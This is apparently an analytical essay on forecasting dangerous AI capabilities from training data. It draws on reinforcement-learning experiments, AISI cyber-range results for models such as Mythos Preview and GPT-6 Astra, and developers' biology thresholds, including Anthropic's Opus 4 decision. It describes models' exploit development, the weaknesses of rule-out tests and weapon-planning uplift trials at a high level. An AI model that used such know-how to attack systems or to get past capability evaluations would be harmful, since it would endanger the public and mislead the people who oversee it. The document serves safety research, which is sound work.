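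This formula leaves out a model's ability to notice a mistake and try again, which helps a great deal. If a model is 95 percent reliable at each step, catches 80 percent of its mistakes and gets one more try after each mistake it catches, its effective reliability is 98.8 percent per step, and it completes 20 steps 79 percent of the time.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 19 of a task's 20 steps need only general skill, but the other needs a rare fact that the model gets right 5 percent of the time. Raising the model's reliability on each of the 19 steps from 95 to 99 percent raises overall success from about 2 to 4 percent, and perfect reliability on them would raise it only to 5 percent. Filtering the rare fact out of the training data could therefore still prevent the model from completing the task, unless the user or a search tool supplies the fact.

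### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Leading models get much of their reliability from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, a developer could forecast the result from the pretrained model. Rathi and Radford use this view to motivate their work on data filtering, writing that post-training "simply elicits" capabilities a model already has from pretraining.

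Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provide the best-known evidence for it. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt,

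pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model with a 1 percent chance per attempt has a 72 percent chance of at least one success in 128.

The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. This wasn't mainly luck, since the researchers read the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them found at least one answer with valid reasoning.

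An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the average and still make some problems harder to solve:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, did not teach models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They conclude that distillation from a stronger model did, since it raised scores however many attempts the model was given. They leave open whether much more training, or training in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns, would change the result for reinforcement learning.

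*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers another explanation for the fall at high k. It found that reinforcement learning made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but that other problems became unsolvable as training went on. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even while a model gains new abilities.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether models can learn to combine skills they already have, using invented functions that transform strings of letters. Their models first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught them to handle combinations they had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.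 Training on the same data by predicting the next token had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the models to combine them.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could observe the new procedures directly. They pretrained a model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then rewarded the model only for reaching the right final symbol. The hardest problems needed shortcuts, because applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had for its answer.

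Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 such problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterward, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to replace "bae" with "a" in one move, and it reused shortcuts like this on other problems. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect when trained to simplify logical circuits.

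They also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can favour valid shortcuts. The training method they used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, and

push towards a shortcut ∝ share of right answers that use it − share of wrong answers that use it

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. If a valid shortcut appears in both right answers and one of the six wrong ones, the difference between its share of right answers and its share of wrong ones is 1 − 0.17, or 0.83, and the model will use it more. An invalid shortcut that appears in one right answer and five wrong ones has a difference of 0.5 − 0.83, or −0.33, so the model will use it less. A simpler method that only imitates right answers would have taught both shortcuts.

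In other experiments, models combined what they had learned much less. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on harder puzzles from 47.0 to 95.7 percent for models that had seen both methods, mainly because they learned which method suited which puzzle. For models that had seen only the forward method, accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.3 percent. The models also learned to solve longer chains of puzzles only if they had seen two-part chains before reinforcement learning. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan's results.

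*OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models improved strongly on separate mathematical skills, but these gains did not reliably carry over to problems combining them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to build expressions with structures they had not seen, but remained weak at some, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where most of the operations are nested on the right.

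### Why the experiments disagree

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills depends on what the model can do before that training starts. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134. The second adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, turning 82134 into 12134. The models performed each operation almost perfectly. Some also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on combined problems.

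Each cell gives accuracy on one attempt before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

None of the models trained without combined examples solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Gemma still learned to combine the operations during reinforcement learning. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before this stage. These rare successes gave the training something to reward, because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, has no better attempt to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails.

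This could explain much of the disagreement. In Krishnamurthy's experiment, the models that saw no examples of chains may never have solved one by accident, while Yuan's models may have done so often enough to learn. Researchers could check this by counting each model's successes on the training problems before training begins.

Other studies give developers reason to train on combined tasks directly. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4 percent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training only on the separate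 skills may not be enough for a model to perform combined tasks.

The two sides partly mean different things by a new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that training mainly improves existing skills, but argues that this lets a model complete chains of reasoning it previously could not. Both may be right, but a developer setting safeguards should care if a model's success rate on a task rises from one in a thousand to nine in ten, even if the pretrained model could already do the task in principle.

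### Proofs that nobody had written

Most of these experiments use toy tasks because researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on. Open mathematical problems give similar assurance without toy tasks, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the disproof. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional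 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

The facts reading of the training-data bound had already failed on simpler problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, and these proofs are far more impressive counterexamples. It is less clear whether they also refute the procedures reading. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules found in textbooks, so a defender could say the model only applied known procedures in a new order. But then the reading allows a model to prove any theorem that has a proof, so it no longer rules anything out.

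The reading makes a testable prediction only if its defenders use larger pieces, such as whole proof techniques, and list them before seeing the result. The prediction would then fail if a new proof used a technique missing from the list, though mathematicians might disagree about whether it did.

A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and have a program check each one quickly. Some steps in breaking into a computer offer similarly quick feedback, but someone growing a virus may wait days to learn whether a step worked. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about biological weapons than about tasks that a computer can check.

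### What the procedures reading still predicts

If training data lacks one of the skills an ability requires, that can be good evidence that the model lacks the ability. It is poor evidence if the data lacks only examples of the skills being combined. In Krishnamurthy's experiments, models that had learned only the forward method solved 10.7 percent of the harder puzzles suited to the backward method before reinforcement learning and 11.0 percent after it. Qu's models that had learned only one of the two operations scored zero on combined problems before and after training. The prediction that a model lacks the ability holds as long as the model cannot work out the missing skill and nobody supplies it through a prompt, a tool or further training.

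A forecaster can use this by measuring the pieces and the whole separately, before reinforcement learning. Qu suggests testing each piece on its own and recording the lowest score, then counting how often the model completes the whole task in many attempts:

| Pieces | Complete solutions | Likely effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All reliable | Some | Successes become much more frequent |
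| All reliable | None seen | Uncertain, because one rare success in training may be enough |
| At least one missing | None seen | Little, until the model gets the missing piece |

It is also useful to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and see whether it can finish:

gap = success with the first t steps supplied − success from the start

Suppose a model completes a ten-step task 2 percent of the time on its own, but 60 percent of the time after a tester supplies the first three steps. The 2 percent score would be reassuring only if the model's users did not know how to do those three steps.

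Testing pieces one at a time can also mislead. Some of Qu's models had learned the addition step only from 300 combined examples. They scored 0 to 1 percent when Qu asked for that step by itself, but after reinforcement learning they solved 17 to 40 percent of the combined problems. A tester would have recorded the step as missing even though the models could already use it in combined problems. Qu also hasn't shown that testing the pieces improves on a forecast made by counting complete solutions.

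The hardest part is deciding what the pieces are. Qu knew both operations because the experiment defined them. For a real hazardous task, experts would have to list the steps, allow for other ways to reach the same result, and decide which steps a model could learn from harmless text. Mathematical answers have been traced to documents about lines and angles, which suggests that many general procedures come from harmless text. The most useful pieces to look for are therefore specific to the task, hard to derive, and hard for a user to find elsewhere.

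## Cyber attack capability as a test case

Breaking into a computer system mostly takes ordinary programming skill, which models can learn from any large corpus, so a forecaster has little attack-specific material to search for in the training data. In 2026 several models became much better at breaking into systems within months, so we can compare what we would have forecast from their training data with what happened.

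### A subject that a filter cannot isolate

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner did not intend. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then develop an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. People find vulnerabilities by reading the program, working out how it behaves in unusual conditions and running it to check, which is also how programmers look for the cause of a crash.

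Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the same improvements that made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026.

A developer that wanted to filter out this ability would have two poor options. It could delete hacking tutorials and published descriptions of known vulnerabilities. The model would know fewer facts, such as which version of a program has which flaw, but would still learn how programs fail from code, manuals and discussions of bugs. Or the developer could delete the code too, but the model would then lose the programming ability that many customers pay for. O'Brien and colleagues had an easier task with hazardous biology, because they could discard about 8 percent of their documents and keep most ordinary science.

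When Roland and colleagues filtered cybersecurity text out of the training data, their models did worse at predicting such text, but the researchers did not test whether the models could find or exploit a vulnerability. A model could be bad at predicting the next word of a security manual and still be good at finding mistakes in code.

### What a forecast in March 2026 would have predicted

In this test case, a forecaster has full access to Anthropic's training corpus in March 2026 and has to predict how well the company's next model will do at cyber attacks. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but almost never managed to develop an exploit by itself.

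If the training-data bound limits a model to the facts in its corpus, the next model could describe published vulnerabilities but could not find unpublished ones. If the bound limits a model to the procedures its corpus demonstrates, the forecaster could rule out little, because the corpus demonstrates nearly every common programming technique and many methods of attack. But the same was true of Opus 4.6's corpus, so this second reading gave no reason to expect a sudden change.

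The quantity reading gives a more definite answer, but that answer was badly wrong. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ExploitBench, which contains 41 previously repaired vulnerabilities in the software that Chrome uses to run code from web pages. The model receives the vulnerable version and the repair, and a program checks how much control its exploit achieves. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41, counting its successes across several attempts. No other model reached that level on any of them with the same setup.

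Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on trivia rose by about 10 percentage points when the number of relevant documents grew tenfold. On that curve, going from zero to 51 percent would take about 100,000 times as many documents. Anthropic cannot have found that much more writing about security. The curve describes recall of facts, so it was unlikely to fit exploits, but a forecaster who counts documents has no better curve.

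Forecasts that ignored the corpus and extended past test scores also failed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the length of security task that leading models complete 80 percent of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. If this length doubles every d months, then

length after t months = starting length × 2^(t/d)

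In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long experts would need, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. It estimated this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months of growth from there would give 27 minutes at the first rate and 39 at the second. Even a starting point three times as high would give only about two hours at the faster rate. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks that experts would need eight hours or more to do.

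The extrapolation at least predicted steady improvement, and the institute had noticed the acceleration before Mythos Preview appeared. The institute's estimates for long tasks are rough because it had only six such tasks and few measurements of how long people take.

### Mythos Preview and its later version

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company withheld the model from general release largely because of its cybersecurity skills. Anthropic instead let organisations that maintain important software use it for defensive work.

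Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This suggests large uplift for novices, although nobody measured how the engineers would have done without the model.

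AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives outside measurements from April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

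Both of the institute's ranges were fairly easy targets. They had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model began with network access and explicit instructions to attack. It failed to finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. However, it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

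In May the institute reported results for a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each step right 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 in 10 attempts, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 in 10. A small gain in reliability at each step could therefore double the completion rate. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be due to luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that the older one could not finish.

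The two versions probably shared most or all of their pretraining. If so, a search of the corpus would have produced the same forecast for both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today reports that it averaged 71.4 percent on the hardest separate challenges, slightly above the 68.6 percent AISI then gave for Mythos Preview.

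### A network with no planted way in

The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security company. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and security specialists reviewed its design. The builders of the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses for models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted attack route.

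AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on the Zero Energy cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the totals at 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

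| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received a goal but no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The people who built the network did not know of any route to the goal, so no training document could have described the one the models took.

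The test conditions helped the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. But the models might have done better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide. The institute did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

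A pass-or-fail test also makes the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look sharper than it probably was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already succeeding at some of the challenges.

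### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security tests into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had concluded that the two models were equally good, partly based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview.

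The index mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in discovering vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use at the time, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

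So the forecaster in March would have missed a large jump in exploiting vulnerabilities and perhaps a small one in finding them. Models before Mythos Preview could already find many vulnerabilities but could rarely exploit them.

### Two explanations for the abilities

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible because an exploit takes many dependent steps, and small gains in reliability matter greatly in long tasks. Before Mythos Preview, AI progress in security had also kept pace with progress in programming. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for security tasks, close to the 4.2 months it estimated from METR's results on software tasks.

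Other results make it very unlikely that the model was only repeating what it had read. Carlini and colleagues point out that a vulnerability nobody knew about cannot have been in the training data. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 became public after the models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview exploited every one in simulation. In one ExploitBench problem, the model used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the test, had once discussed privately with another expert. They had dismissed it as too complex, and no public information described it.

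Like the mathematical proofs, these examples are less of a problem for the procedures reading than for the facts reading, because a new vulnerability can be a familiar kind of mistake in a new place. According to Epoch AI, the browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but found that it had not uncovered any entirely new classes of vulnerability. Lee's example comes closest to a new procedure, though it may have been a new combination of known ones.

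The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model on security tasks. No public document confirms this suspicion, which rests partly on how well security suits reinforcement learning. Open-source software provides a huge supply of targets, and a program can check whether an attack worked. A company that already trains models on programming has most of the tools it needs, and it could turn the security tests from its own safety assessments into training tasks.

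Mythos Preview's scores are also consistent with its having practised security. They improved most in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other subjects. Opus 4.6 had produced two successes in the Firefox experiment, and Qu found that reinforcement learning can build on rare successes. If a model succeeds on 0.5 percent of attempts, 64 attempts have a 27 percent chance of including at least one success.

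When AISI added Mythos Preview to its estimate from METR's software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The model was therefore only slightly ahead of the trend in programming, but far ahead of it in security. If general programming skill had caused the whole jump, we might expect the two leads to be closer in size. This is only weak further evidence that something else contributed, because adding one model can change an average trend only a little and the two sets of tasks differ in length and difficulty.

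The explanations may also overlap. A developer could train a model to find and repair vulnerabilities, regard this as programming, and say accurately that it had not explicitly trained the model to attack. Anthropic's *System Card* does not settle the matter. It describes training on a private mix of internet text, other datasets and text generated by models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but this description does not list the training tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is similarly general. It attributes the model, which scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

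Researchers could test the explanations with an open-weight model. They could train one copy on ordinary programming tasks and another on a mixture of programming and security tasks, using the same amount of computation, and then compare how well the two copies write exploits. If the first copy improved nearly as much as the second, that would be much stronger support for Anthropic's explanation.

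### What each explanation means for a forecast

If Anthropic's explanation is right, a forecast from security-related data fails, because the model would still become dangerous as it got better at programming, even if the corpus contained the same hacking tutorials as before, or none. If all code counts as relevant data, as a defender of the training-data bound could argue, then every model trained to program has the relevant data, and the forecaster cannot use that data to tell Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Scores on long programming tasks would give a better warning than anything in the corpus.

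If Anthropic did train the model on security tasks, the bound may hold, since the model learned what it practised, but only if we count training environments as data. An environment is a simulated computer, a task and a program that checks the result. It doesn't need to contain a written solution, because the model generates its own attempts. With 1,000 environments and 500 attempts at each, the model would learn from 500,000 attempts, none of which existed when the developer searched its corpus.

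A developer could list these environments before training and forecast from the list. It could also leave out the security tasks, and would lose far less by doing so than by deleting code from the corpus. Outsiders can do neither, because they cannot see the environments. They also could not tell whether a sudden rise in a model's scores came from new practice on security tasks or from general improvement.

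The explanations also lead to different predictions about which developers will catch up. If the jump required a better general model, developers with less computation should lag. If it mainly required practice, they could build similar environments and might catch up within about a year, even with smaller models. AISI has found that open-weight models are closer to the leading models in security than they were in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. But it warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

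In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public less than four months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and describes stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI had plenty of computing power and could have built its own security environments, so its speed is consistent with either explanation. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview with much less pretraining would be better evidence that the capability came from practice.

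## Setting thresholds and forecasting when they will be crossed

After testing a new model, a developer has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Large developers now mostly make this decision under a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of ability to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### From a score to a decision

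A framework starts from a danger, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer sets a capability threshold for that danger and chooses tests to measure how close a model is to it. The developer also promises to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back if the model reaches the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers have largely converged on one threshold for biology. A model crosses it when its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person needs to create a biological threat.

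No test can measure that directly. Developers rely mostly on rule-out tests, where they take a low score to show that a model is below the threshold. A rule-in test has a higher bar, and passing it should show that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with people.

The training-data bound matters most for the rule-out tests. A low score on a knowledge test shows, at best, that a model's weights contain little knowledge of the subject. To conclude that the model would be no help with a weapon, the developer must also assume that the missing knowledge won't come from another source.

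A developer may also skip slower and more expensive tests because a model scored low. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common kind of assessment that compares a new model with an older one the developer already considers safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it carries less risk. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, begins with preliminary, low-cost tests.

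Some developers publish little beyond the quick tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer whose biological and chemical testing consisted of four benchmarks: the biology and chemistry sets of WMDP, the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and BioLP-Bench, which covers laboratory procedures. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, VCT is substantially more informative about real danger than WMDP or LAB-Bench because its questions target practical knowledge that people need to work with animal viruses.

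Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into zones using a similar set of tests. A model below its "yellow line" is suitable for routine release, one above it needs stronger safeguards, and one above the "red line" should not be released or developed further until the risk falls. For biology, the lab could not rule out from these quick tests that most of the models were above the yellow line, and wrote that any firmer claim would need detailed study of how an attack might happen.

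### The current rules of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could develop a new weapon by using the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy sets no test or score for either threshold. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months in which it argues from all of its evidence.

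Anthropic (2026) describes how it applied these rules to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. The company assumed that Haiku 5.5 had reached the lower threshold and applied the matching safeguards, so it did not need a low score to justify the release. It ran only automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was much less capable than its leading models. Several more capable models had not reached the higher threshold, so the company inferred that Haiku 5.5 had not either.

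That reasoning holds only if a weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not very worried by this because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Vaccaro and colleagues note that, for biology, the company tracks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning uplift.

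OpenAI improves its models often, sometimes without a major new training run. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* therefore describes a growing set of automated tests, along with slower "deep dives" in which experts check that those tests measure the right things. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the company treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. On that view, a low closed-book score is not enough to conclude that a model lacks an ability. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, although it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High or lower.

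Google DeepMind, also among the 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its 2025 framework adds lower alert thresholds so that a test can give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. This safety margin works only if the test measures an ability that improves before the dangerous one does.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

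In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release two models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons, compared with what they could have done with 2023 tools.

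The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. According to the company's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a model needed the higher level of protection if it had reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Its main biological tests for ASL-3 gave these results:

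| Test | Limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning how to acquire a weapon | 2.8 times or less is acceptable, 5 times or more is not | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
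| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Not reached |

The questions about biological weapons gave the most reassuring result. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of the 33 questions, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer relying on this test would have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one. But Opus 4 had improved greatly on the long virology tasks, where an agent had to design sequences and write laboratory procedures. On the first task, it passed the threshold for ruling the danger in, although this was its best score in five attempts.

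The threshold of 27 out of 33 questions was also very high. An expert compared with the average of other experts should come out ahead on about half of the questions, and the chance of doing so on 27 or more is then only about 1 in 6,000. A score of 17 is roughly what an ordinary expert would get, yet it counted as well below the level of concern. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* similarly argues that some company tests now have thresholds so high that real virologists would fall below them. Anthropic itself considered this test unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

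Anthropic ran LAB-Bench without giving models search or biological software, and counted a model as reaching the threshold only if it matched people on all four parts. Opus 4 matched people on three but was far behind at interpreting figures. A person who can read a graph could describe it to the model, so failing that part is weak evidence that the model could not help them.

The trial of planning came closest to measuring the threshold itself. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, give or take 13 points, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent, again give or take 13. If we treat these margins as independent errors, the uplift is

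63 / 25 ≈ 2.5, give or take 2.5 × √((13/63)² + (13/25)²) ≈ 1.4

The range runs from about 1.1 to 3.9, which includes the limit of 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range that ends at about 2.7, just below the limit. The upper limit of 5 was of little use, because even a group with perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high as the control group. Opus 4 was also below Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

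Some of the evidence suggested less risk. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that both still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. But the specialists also thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show this. It released Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards. The decision on Sonnet 4 took more judgement than the word "threshold" suggests, because both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation.

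### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required its tests to give a warning while a model was still short of a threshold by a factor of six in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one subject to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins confidently. It replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. The revised policy also required Anthropic to repeat its full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Those rules were still in place for Opus 4.

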